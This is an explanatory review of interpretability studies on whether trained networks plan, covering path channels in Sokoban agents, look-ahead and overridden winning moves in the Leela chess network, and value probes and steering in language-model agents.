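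The researchers also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead from a layer's entire memory. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes, but they did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw observation. The network's plan seems to be more like a map marked with arrows than a list of moves.

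A network could contain an accurate map of its future pushes without planning. If it acted on fixed habits that were regular enough, it could form that map without ever comparing two routes.

### Watching the arrows change

For the second step, the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board and followed them from tick to tick. The arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the arrows first ran from a box down a corridor to a nearby target, but a box in that corridor would have cut the agent off from another box and target. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route for the same box. In another level, the arrows ran from two boxes to the same target until one box's route switched to a different target. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several could grow during a single tick.

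The researchers then changed levels while the agent was playing. When they added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows switched to the shortcut in three of the five examples shown. They also tested levels with no agent on the board. The arrows still joined boxes to targets, but in some of these levels the whole plan faded after many steps, and the researchers could not explain why.

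These are all selected pictures of hand-made levels, and their captions often say that the agent "realises" something, so they should be read with the same caution as the Atari heat maps. Two measurements provide stronger evidence. Over 1,000 episodes that began with five thinking steps, the arrows became better at predicting the agent's later behaviour as the ticks passed. The researchers also varied the corridor length in levels like the 200 described above. The agent solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed two thinking steps to do so at 10 squares and three at 14. A search that works back from the far end of the corridor would produce this pattern, but so might information that travels slowly, which is one reason the study's third step was necessary.

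### Making the agent take the long way round

A network can find a good move by looking ahead and still play a different one, as has happened in chess. To test whether the arrows affect what the agent does, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result. The agent had to choose where to walk in some levels and where to push a box in others. Without intervention, it took the short route.

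A trained probe has one vector of 32 weights for each answer. The researchers added the vector for "never" to the activations at every square of the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. As a baseline, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size. They made 200 levels of each kind by rotating and mirroring 25 designs.

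| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe's vectors sent the agent the long way in 94.6% of cases and random vectors did so in about 30%, so the meaning of the probe's vectors accounts for roughly 60 to 70 percentage points. Random vectors may sometimes work because almost any disturbance along the short route can put the agent off it, leaving only the long route. For box routes, the probe's vectors beat random ones by 25 points in the first layer, which is modest evidence, and by 76 points in the third, which is very strong evidence. The random results varied too much for a single random set to be a good baseline. In the third layer, their standard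 deviation for agent routes was 38 points around an average of 28%, so at least one of the five random sets must have worked most of the time.

In the levels with the sealed corridor, the edit had to make the agent solve a level it otherwise failed, which merely disturbing the network would be unlikely to do. The researchers added the vector for "the agent will step here" at the mouth of the corridor and changed nothing about the box that the agent was about to push. This edit was highly successful in the second layer. The agent pushed the box out of the way instead of onto the target, then solved the level without any thinking steps.

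By the definition used here, the later step into the corridor was a reason for the present push, because changing that step changed the push. The corresponding test in the maze with the key and the door would be to edit the network's forecast of going through the door and see whether the detour to the key disappears.

### What AI researchers found in the same network

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave AI research agents the same network and the same question, whether it forms plans and how these guide its behaviour. They withheld the original findings and switched off web access. In each run, six agents built on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose their own experiments and wrote papers for one another to read. Another AI agent combined the results into a report, which an automated grader checked against 11 findings from the original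 study. On a sample of reports, the grader agreed with one of the original study's authors in 64 of 66 cases.

Over three runs, the agents recovered 75.8% of the findings on average:

| Kind of finding | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Future moves can be read from the activations | 99.1% |
| How plans form and change | 63.9% |
| Editing the plan changes the behaviour | 60.5% |

The research agents were nearly perfect at probing but much less reliable at testing whether what they found affected the network's behaviour. Du and Chung removed a supervising agent and periodic self-reviews, both of which had discouraged the other agents from dropping a line of work. Recovery fell to 57.9%, with a large drop for findings about interventions. The agents kept probing for new things but seldom used the results to change the network's behaviour. People likewise rarely followed up Atari heat maps with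 experiments.

This partly replicates the probing results, but the replication isn't fully independent, because Chung is an author of both studies and the checklist gives credit for agreeing with the first. The 2025 paper might also have been in the underlying models' training data. Du and Chung acknowledge this, but note that a finding only counted if the agents supplied experimental evidence for it, and that other AI research systems built on the same models recovered only 6% to 19%. Those models date from earlier in 2026, so newer ones may do better.

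The agents missed the finding that plans grow from both ends, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The original evidence for this was weaker than for any other finding, since it consisted of pictures of arrows. A second group of researchers has since found the same two-way growth in a network's weights.

### Plans that need no probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another DRC network with three layers and three ticks, trained for 2 billion steps. They inspected all 96 of its memory channels by hand and found that they could interpret many of them directly. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high activation at a square means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right.

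| What the channels hold | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| A box's path, in one direction | 20 |
| The agent's path, in one direction | 10 |
| Paths in several directions combined | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Locations, mostly of targets | 8 |
| No label | 21 |

The researchers call the first three groups, 59 channels in all, path channels. Some cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover later moves. This avoids conflicts that would arise with a single set of arrows. For example, if one box has to cross a square going right and another has to cross it later going down, a long-term channel can hold the second push until the agent has made the first.

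To test the labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier, so the network had to recompute it from the latest observation alone. On medium-difficulty levels, the solve rate fell by 57.6% when they did this to the path channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels, they repeated the test on random sets of 37 of them, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%. This fairer comparison still shows that the network stores its plan mainly in the path channels.

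The 21 unlabelled channels are among the 37, so what they carry from one moment to the next cannot matter very much. They may still be relevant, because the test removed only their memory and not what they compute afresh from each observation. They are also similar to some of the labelled channels. When the researchers tried to reconstruct each channel from the objects on the board and the moves still to come, the reconstructions had a 40% correlation with the real activations for unlabelled channels and 48% for the combined path channels. Some of the unlabelled channels may well hold parts of the plan in a form that nobody recognised.

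The researchers also overwrote channels to make the agent take a different next action. This worked in 86.3% of cases with the box channels and 53.2% with the agent channels, which only matter when the agent isn't pushing a box. With linear probes, the figures were 82.5% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes also give weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect it. That seems a good explanation for the gap in the agent's moves, but for box pushes the probes worked nearly as well as the channels.

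### A small plan worked by hand

Because the researchers knew which channels hold the plan, they could examine the weights that connect them. In a convolutional layer, these weights form small grids called kernels, which determine how much each square's activation adds to its neighbours at the next tick. In the channels for pushing right, one kernel passes activation to the square on the right, extending a route forwards from a box, and another passes it to the left, extending a route backwards from a target. Weaker kernels pass activation between channels for different directions, so a route can turn. Obstacles put negative values into the channels, and the same kernels spread these too.

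A board with nine squares is enough to show how this produces a plan. (The squares round the edge, where the agent stands to push, are left out.)

| Box | Floor | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| **Floor** | **Wall** | **Wall** |
| **Floor** | **Floor** | **Target** |

The box can go right, where it gets stuck against a wall, or down twice and then right twice to the target. Each possible push has a number, which starts at 1 for both pushes from the box's square and 0 for the rest. At every tick, each number becomes itself plus half of the number one step earlier on the same route and half of the number one step later. The wall counts as −2 throughout, and the target as +2.

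| Push | Start | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right from the box's square | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Right from the top middle | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.63 |
| Down from the box's square | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Down from the middle left | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Right from the bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Right from the bottom middle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.38 |

At tick 1, the good route has grown by one square from the box and by one from the target. At tick 2, the two halves meet in the bottom left corner. Meanwhile, the wall has made the top middle negative, and this spreads back to the box. By tick 3, "down" leads "right" by 1.75 to 0.25 at the box's square, although the two started equal. The dead end disappears because the kernels that extend a route also carry negative values back along it, so the procedure needs no separate rule for backtracking.

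The real network adds a step in which different directions at the same square suppress each other. If we subtract the other direction's value from each number here, "down" becomes 1.5 and "right" becomes −1.5, so only the downward push remains. The weights in this example are invented. In the real network, straight extensions are stronger than turns, each direction has several channels, and other functions keep the numbers from growing without limit.

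The researchers tested these mechanisms by interfering with them. In one level, they turned the negative values at a wall into positive ones, and the plan ran through the wall. They then made the same change in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to fade next to a negative square. This prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but in only 48.9% in the short-term channels, where negative values also have other uses. When they removed the connections between the channels for "down" and "right" in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

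Knowing the mechanism also helped to repair a failure. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards and could not solve zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15, because the activations faded as the route got longer. Multiplying the weights that update its memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. Action probabilities would have shown that the agent was failing, but not that the activations were fading along the route.

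### What the network prefers

Training penalised the agent 0.1 for every step, which favours short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network looks for the shortest route, using a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They filled the network's memory in advance with most of both routes, leaving a gap of two squares in each, and the network chose the longer route. When they left a gap of three squares in the longer route and two in the shorter, it chose the shorter.

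The network therefore seems to favour the route that connects first. In normal play this is usually also the shortest route, since routes grow at the same speed from their ends. This preference is a mild example of a proxy goal. The researchers could only expose it by writing half-finished plans into the network's memory, since changing the level would not have separated it as cleanly from a preference for the shortest route.

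Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. They say it settles the question of whether such agents exist. The evidence that the network searches is strong, but the evidence that it assigns values to outcomes is weaker, because the activations in the path channels do not reflect a route's length and the competition between directions has fixed biases unrelated to reward. Whether the network has a goal depends on how broadly "goal" is defined.

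### How far the finding extends

Sokoban suits this kind of network unusually well. The network's memory has one position for each square of the board, a push affects only neighbouring squares, and a convolution passes information between neighbours. Routes also have obvious start and end points. A network that controls a robot or writes text has no such board on which to represent its plans, so a researcher would have to guess much more about what to look for.

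The result holds beyond a single training run. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks of the same design and found path channels and extension kernels in all of them, and the competition between directions in most. Bush and colleagues found evidence of plans in two differently shaped DRC networks and in a residual network, a more ordinary design with 24 blocks and no memory. In the residual network, the one-square probes for box pushes improved up to about the tenth block and those for the agent's moves up to about the sixteenth, so the network may compute where the boxes should go first. Edits to its first block worked very well but required vectors four times as large. All of these networks are small and keep a grid that matches the board. Outside Sokoban, Bush and colleagues report only preliminary results from Mini PacMan, another grid game.

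Even in Sokoban, the explanation is incomplete. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to a second and then returns to the first, which shortens its walk. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the network determines when to switch. They also found that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan the agent follows, even when the new plan is no better.

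## Chess: a correct move found and then overridden

Editing the Sokoban network's plan usually changed what the agent did. In thousands of chess positions, however, a network contains information about a winning line but still gives another move the highest probability.

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. It combines a neural network with a search that tries out continuations. The network takes a position and gives a probability to every legal move, and it can also play without the search. On its own, it reaches a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess.

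The network is a transformer, the design also used for language models. It keeps 768 activations for each of the 64 squares and updates them in 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads that carry information between squares. A move's score depends only on the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. A separate value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

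The policy network learns from search. From each position in a training game, the search explores many continuations and returns most often to the moves that turn out well. If 600 of its 800 visits go to one move, the network learns to give that move a probability of 0.75. The probability therefore predicts the share of visits a search would give the move, not the chance that the move wins.

### Looking ahead to the third move

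Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether the network itself looks ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, which are positions with a single winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then checkmates on h4. The researchers count each side's turn as a move, so the rook's is the third.

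Their main method was activation patching, which works like the swaps between mazes. They made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's output. They then copied the activations of one square in one layer from this board into a run on the original puzzle, and measured how far the log odds of the winning move, log(p/(1 − p)), fell.

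The weaker network helps select changes that matter only to a player who calculates. A simple rule about the current position should mostly give the same result with or without them.

In layer 10, overwriting the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The altered square and the first move's landing square also had large effects, as one would expect. Among all the other squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would take 50% to 37%.

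The researchers then investigated how this information reaches the first move. The attention head L12H12, in layer 12, often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The head has 4,096 links between squares. Setting only the link between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so there must be other routes or ways of choosing the move.

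Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece. The researchers took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of the square where it lands. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. In the example, the block would keep the network from registering what a rook on h4 attacks. Blocking the heads for other pieces in the same way had little effect.

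Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move lands, given where the first move lands. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's landing square mattered in most types of puzzle. A probe for the seventh move did poorly, but better than on a random network. Head L12H12 was most important when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and when the line ends in checkmate. Other heads mattered more in some of the longer lines.

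Cruz also tested 609 positions in which Leela gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Disturbing the landing square of one line's third move often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This suggests that the network considers more than one line, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of the network with sparser versions and also report that Leela processes moves in parallel.

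These results might come from recognising patterns that span several moves. A network could have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 works when a rook can reach h4 and the king has no escape. It would then need to represent the rook's access to h4 and carry that information to g6, so patching and probing would give much the same results. Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. However, L12H12 responded to the same relation between squares whether it occurred at moves one to three or later in the line, which is evidence against the network having learned a long list of unrelated patterns. In either case, information about later moves affects the present one, and "look-ahead" below means only that.

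### Reading a move from a middle layer

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports that middle layers sometimes favour the solution to a puzzle that the full network gets wrong. A 2026 revision of the paper investigates why.

They adapted the logit lens, a method for language models that applies the network's output step to an earlier layer. In Leela, each layer performs this update twice, once for attention and once for a part that processes each square separately:

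new activations = normalise(α × old activations + what this part adds)

Here α is a constant of about 2.34. To read layer 12, the researchers run the network as usual up to that layer, replace everything later layers would add with zero, and keep the normalising steps. They then pass the result to the ordinary policy output, which gives a probability for every legal move.

The layers are numbered from 0 to 14, and the readouts played chess against one another. The readout after layer 0 was rated 609, compared with 1,117 after layer 11, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. The readouts clearly contain information about good moves, but those from the middle layers play much worse than the full network.

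### A mate in two

In one puzzle, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. Every other move loses. The readouts gave these probabilities:

| Readout | Queen takes on f1 | Three other queen captures | Queen retreats to c8 | Bishop retreats to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 52.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 43.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 29.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
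| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 5.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 16.1% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Output | 5.8% | 0.6% | 37.0% | 4.4% |

The winning move is already the most probable after layer 0, but this is weak evidence that the network has found the mate. Queen captures together have 98% of the probability at that point, so the readout may only reflect a general bias towards them. By layer 12, the capture on f1 is clearly more probable than the other three. Two layers later, the most probable move is the queen's retreat to c8, which leaves Black losing by the equivalent of almost five pawns.

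The output gives the mating move 5.8% and the bishop's retreat 4.4%. From these numbers alone, both look like similar minor options. The readouts show that, before the output, the mating move had been the leading candidate and the bishop's retreat had never risen above 3%.

Cutting the L12H12 link from the third move's landing square lowered the final probability of the mating capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. Information about the third move was therefore still supporting the capture, but something else outweighed it. By the definition used here, that information was not a reason for the retreat, because the retreat remains the top move without it. A test that recorded only the chosen move would have missed this influence.

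### 8,648 forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call such cases forgotten puzzles. They searched the Lichess collection for positions where the winning move ranked first in some earlier readout but not at the output. They also required that a weaker network gave the move less than 5%, and that the full network gave each of the player's later moves more than 50% when the game reached that move. This left 8,648 positions.

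They repeated the look-ahead tests and got results similar to those for solved puzzles. Overwriting the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect in 85.9% of the puzzles that allowed a clean comparison. Cutting the single link in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

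So a researcher could find the look-ahead mechanism, confirm that it affects the probabilities, and still wrongly predict that the network would play the winning move. Finding an algorithm inside a network doesn't show that the algorithm determines the output. Researchers have reported similar cases in language models.

It is less certain that look-ahead originally put the winning move on top. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the winning move was on top after layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 link removed the move from the top in 29.9% of them. Cutting all the other links in that head did so in 9.8%, and cutting only the strongest of those other links did so in 5.8%. When they also cut the corresponding link in a second head, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a similar control.

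These are lower bounds, since the information may take other routes. But a preference for captures and checks could explain some of the remaining puzzles, and with more than a dozen readouts per puzzle, one may favour the right move by chance. The description "found by look-ahead and then overridden" is well supported for a substantial minority of the 8,648 puzzles and only plausible for the rest.

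The researchers played each legal move in the forgotten puzzles and ran the network on the resulting positions. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the value output was highest for the position after the winning move. The network can therefore identify the win once the move has been played, but these separate runs on new positions do not show that it had identified the win when choosing. At the puzzle position itself, the value output gave an average win probability of only 21.6%, which rose to 75.6% after the winning move. In the mate in two, it rose from 1.4% to 99.8%.

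### Did the network "think" of the move?

No part of the network receives the probabilities in the table. Layer 13 receives activations, which only the researchers turn into a move at that stage. The table therefore doesn't show that Leela thought of the mate in layer 12 and then changed its mind. As with a linear probe, a readout may show information that the network doesn't use. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, gives this warning for language models.

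Barez and colleagues point out that the method also assumes a middle layer stores information in the format the output step expects. If the format differs, a strong preference may be invisible or a meaningless pattern may look like a preference. This is a particular problem in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that the top predictions from those layers are hard to trust in language models.

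One could train a translator for each layer, but the usual kind, the tuned lens, is trained to reproduce the final output. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in language models, warns that this training would bias the readout towards the final answer. For forgotten puzzles, it would tend to erase the disagreement the researchers want to study.

Sandmann and colleagues' readout has no such bias, and one debatable choice in it makes little difference. They normally remove certain constants from later layers, but keeping them changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer and left almost the same puzzles forgotten. Cutting links gives better evidence, though, because it changes the network's actual output. The evidence supports only the claim that the activations at layer 12 favour the mating move when decoded this way, and that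 some of the information behind it still affects the final probabilities.

### Steering away from safe play

In the forgotten puzzles, the network tends to replace a forcing move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they used the hand-written scoring rules of Stockfish 8, an older chess engine, which score things like king safety and threats separately. For each layer they calculated

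preference = sum over legal moves of (probability of the move × change in the score)

Suppose a sacrifice lowers the king-safety score by 40 and a retreat raises it by 20. A layer's preference is the average of these changes, weighted by the probability it gives each move. A layer that gives the sacrifice 0.7 and the retreat 0.3 has a preference of −22, while one that gives them 0.2 and 0.8 has a preference of +8. In 10,000 positions from ordinary games, the late layers shifted towards protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

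The researchers then calculated which direction in the activations would most increase the full network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. When they subtracted this direction at every square after layer 13, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They had chosen the direction's strength on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, so the result isn't due to tuning on the forgotten ones. On that separate set, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, which raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%. Subtracting random directions had a much smaller effect.

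This shows that weakening a preference for safety is often enough to restore the winning move, but not that the preference caused the failure. A push towards aggressive moves could outweigh whatever had lowered the move's score, even if the cause was unrelated to safety. The same edit also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to restore.

In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so the edit might work simply by favouring such moves. The researchers checked how well each of Stockfish's scores distinguishes these moves and whether this predicted the score's success in steering. The prediction held moderately well, but three of the four safety-related scores worked clearly better than predicted. The fourth, the safety of one's own king, worked only slightly better.

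Steering at layer 2 worked almost as well as steering at layer 13, and about three quarters of the resulting gain in the winning move's log odds appeared only in the final layer. Early steering therefore seems to work mainly by weakening what the final layer does. But Sandmann and colleagues have not identified how the network implements a preference for safety, and they ran these causal tests on only one network, though they found forgotten puzzles in several. A more direct test would remove the components that lower the winning move's score and check whether the network then plays that move without steering.

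### What search does with the lost move

Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on each forgotten puzzle to check whether the training target had caused the failure by favouring the retreat. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the winning move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it. They suggest that the network learned a preference that works in ordinary games and also applies it in positions where it fails.

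Leela's search can correct the error because it doesn't rely on the policy alone. At each step it follows the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value found after the move, P is the policy's probability, N is the number of visits to all moves in the position, n is the number to this one, and c sets the weight of the second term. A low P delays the first visit to the mating move. After that visit, the value output recognises the win, Q rises, and the search keeps returning. The full engine solved 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when it could examine 8 positions, 92.0% with 128 and 99.1% with 2,048.

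Leaving out the last layer would lose more puzzles than it recovers. With no search, the readout after layer 13 solves 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles, or about 3,800, but it fails on about 5,500 of a matching set of 23,601 puzzles that the full network solves.

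## Language-model agents: values they encode and reasons they state

Unlike Leela, which gives a probability to each legal move, a language model has no list of moves to choose from. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a surrounding program turns some of that text into actions, such as clicking a link or running code. The model is still a policy, because it takes a state and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The state is the text so far, which includes the instructions, the agent's earlier actions and whatever the web pages or programs returned. Strictly, this text is an observation, since the agent can't see the rest of the website.

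One can also treat a whole tool call, the piece of text that the program carries out, as a single action. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a shopping agent can search again or buy the item on the page, with these invented numbers:

| Text | First word | Remaining words | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for red running shoes | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Search for red trainers | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
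| Search for running shoes in red | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Buy this item | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

The most probable single text is the purchase, yet the agent searches 70% of the time. The probability of a decision is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it, and a real agent can word a search in countless ways. The probabilities of single tokens can mislead even more. Once the agent starts copying out a product code, each further character has a probability close to 1, even if the agent was almost as likely to choose something else.

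Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act. If the reasoning ends with "so I will buy it", the agent will almost certainly buy the item, but if it started again from the same page, it might reason differently and decide to search again. Estimating how often it would buy requires running it many times from that page and counting the purchases. Even that count would not show whether the item's colour, price or position on the page led to the choice.

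### A probe that picks the better action

Language-model agents often repeat moves that have already failed. The model may not have computed which action is better, or it may have computed this without using it to choose. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, tried to distinguish these two explanations in three open models that are small by current standards: two versions of Qwen2.5 (7 billion and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-20B.

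In one task, the agent had 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid with obstacles. It saw only the four neighbouring cells and kept a record of cells it had already seen. The smaller Qwen model succeeded on 13% of maps, and the other two models on 55% and 58%. The other task was WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the reward depends on how well the purchase matches an instruction.

To train a probe for the better action, the researchers needed a value for each action. In the grid, they used the distance still to go:

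value of a move = −(shortest route to the goal from the next cell, on the map seen so far)

The researchers treated unseen cells as free, so the value depends only on information the agent had. In WebShop, they ran 40 continuations from the point after the model clicked on a product and averaged the final rewards. They then trained linear probes on the models' activations and compared the action each probe ranked highest with the one the model preferred.

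| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the policy right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

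In the grid, the probes were right in at least 97.9% of states, including many where the model chose a worse move. Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation and conclude that agents can represent the value of an action without reliably using it. The gap looks much like the one in the chess network, which favoured a winning move in a middle layer but then played a different move.

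### Has the model evaluated anything?

The corridor shows why the table can't settle this. Policy R favours a step right wherever the coin is. Suppose R's network passes along two numbers, the coin's cell and the agent's cell. A linear probe can subtract the agent's number from the coin's and rank "left" first whenever the result is negative. That probe would be right in all 42 arrangements, while R would prefer the wrong step in the 21 where the coin is on the left. The table would then show "only the probe right" in 50% of states, even though the network never compares two actions.

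The probe itself learned to make the comparison from its training labels. The same could have happened in the grid. Luo and colleagues could read the map seen so far from the activations with very high accuracy. Because the map is so small and unseen cells count as free, the better move often depends on little more than the direction of the goal and which neighbouring cells are blocked. A linear probe might combine these facts by itself.

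Luo and colleagues address the simplest version of this worry by comparing the probe with a rule that ignores obstacles and picks whichever move brings the agent closest to the goal. When a known obstacle made a detour necessary, the rule failed but the probe still ranked the moves correctly. This shows that the probe had access to more than the distance, but not that the model had combined the distance with the obstacles. A harder comparison would train the same probe on a plain list of the known cells, much as Bush and colleagues trained probes on the raw Sokoban board. If the probe on the activations did much better, the model had probably combined at least some of this information itself.

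In WebShop the worry is, if anything, greater. The probe reads the activations where the prompt mentions a product, and these may well contain the product's colour and type and how closely they match the instruction. The probe can learn from the sampled rewards that closer matches lead to higher rewards, whether or not the model itself encodes that link. Ranking products by the words they share with the instruction was already a strong baseline.

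### Pushing along two directions

Changing a value is a better test of whether the model uses it. Luo and colleagues first pushed the activations along the probe's direction, by an amount calculated to raise the decoded value of the better action. This hardly changed the models' preferences at any layer. Larger pushes in the same direction worked at some layers, but with no consistent pattern across the tasks.

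They then learned a direction the other way round. Instead of asking which combination of activations predicts the value, they asked how the activations change when the value changes. In the grid, they compared pairs of prompts that were the same except that one cell was marked as blocked or free. If Δv is the difference in values and Δh the difference in activations, they looked for the matrix B that minimises

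sum over all pairs of |Δh − BΔv|² (plus a small penalty that keeps B from growing too large)

The method, Natural Value Transport, multiplies B by a desired change in value to get the edit. It shifted preferences towards the better action more consistently, mainly in the later layers. Edits of the same size in a random direction, or with the values and activations shuffled before fitting, did not reproduce the pattern.

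The direction that reads a value best can be a poor direction for changing it. Suppose one activation, x, is a product's value plus the length of its description, and another, y, is the length alone. The probe computes x − y, which is exactly the value, but the policy prefers the product with the larger x + y. Moving the activations along the probe's direction raises x and lowers y by the same amount, so x + y stays the same and the policy's preference doesn't change.

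| | x | y | Probe (x − y) | Policy's score (x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A (value 3, length 1) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Product B (value 2, length 2) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| A, pushed along the probe's direction | 6 | −1 | 7 | 5 |
| A, pushed the way value naturally changes | 6 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

The probe ranks A first, but the policy picks B because long descriptions partly sway its choice. Moving along the probe's direction raises x and lowers y by the same amount, so the decoded value rises from 3 to 7 while the policy's score stays at 5. When a product's value actually rises, only x rises, and copying that change makes the policy choose A. The policy in this example therefore does respond to value, but it also responds to description length, which the probe had learned to subtract.

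The natural direction in the grid comes from marking cells as blocked or free, so the edit may work by making the model respond as if an obstacle had appeared, rather than by changing an evaluation of the moves. Channel 55 in the maze network raised the same doubt, because an edit there redirected the mouse by changing where the cheese seemed to be. A test closer to the chess experiments would remove the value information and check whether the better action becomes less probable even in states where the model rejects it.

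Whatever the edits changed, they improved the agents' performance. At each step, Luo and colleagues used the probe to choose an action and the natural direction to push the model towards it. On 100 new maps, the smaller Qwen model's success rate rose from 14% to 30%, GPT-OSS's from 58% to 64% and the larger Qwen model's from 59% to 68%. In WebShop, the larger Qwen model's average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452, with smaller gains for the others. The edits may not account for all of the improvement in the grid, because the researchers also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the map with the valid move that the probe scored highest.

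### Clicking on things that are not there

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a web agent's attempts to use parts of a page that don't exist. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a list of the available actions on each page of various live websites. In one task, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site. It tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, when it could have clicked a link marked "Shop". Of 2,071 actions, 32.6% were attempts to use something that wasn't on the page. Often the agent seemed to have settled on a strategy, such as searching, that the page didn't support.

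A linear probe could partly predict these failures before the model wrote the first token of its answer. Given one invented action and one valid one, it scored the invented one higher about 80% of the time. Here, pushing along the probe's direction did work, correcting 85% of the invented actions and spoiling 7% of the valid ones. The trade is worthwhile because, if those rates held for 1,000 actions with the same mix, the push would correct about 277 and spoil about 47.

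The direction was a limited explanation, though, because it lost much of its effect when the researchers slightly changed how the prompt listed the actions. A direction that represented "this element isn't on the page" should keep its effect when the formatting changes, so the probe had probably picked up something tied to that prompt's layout.

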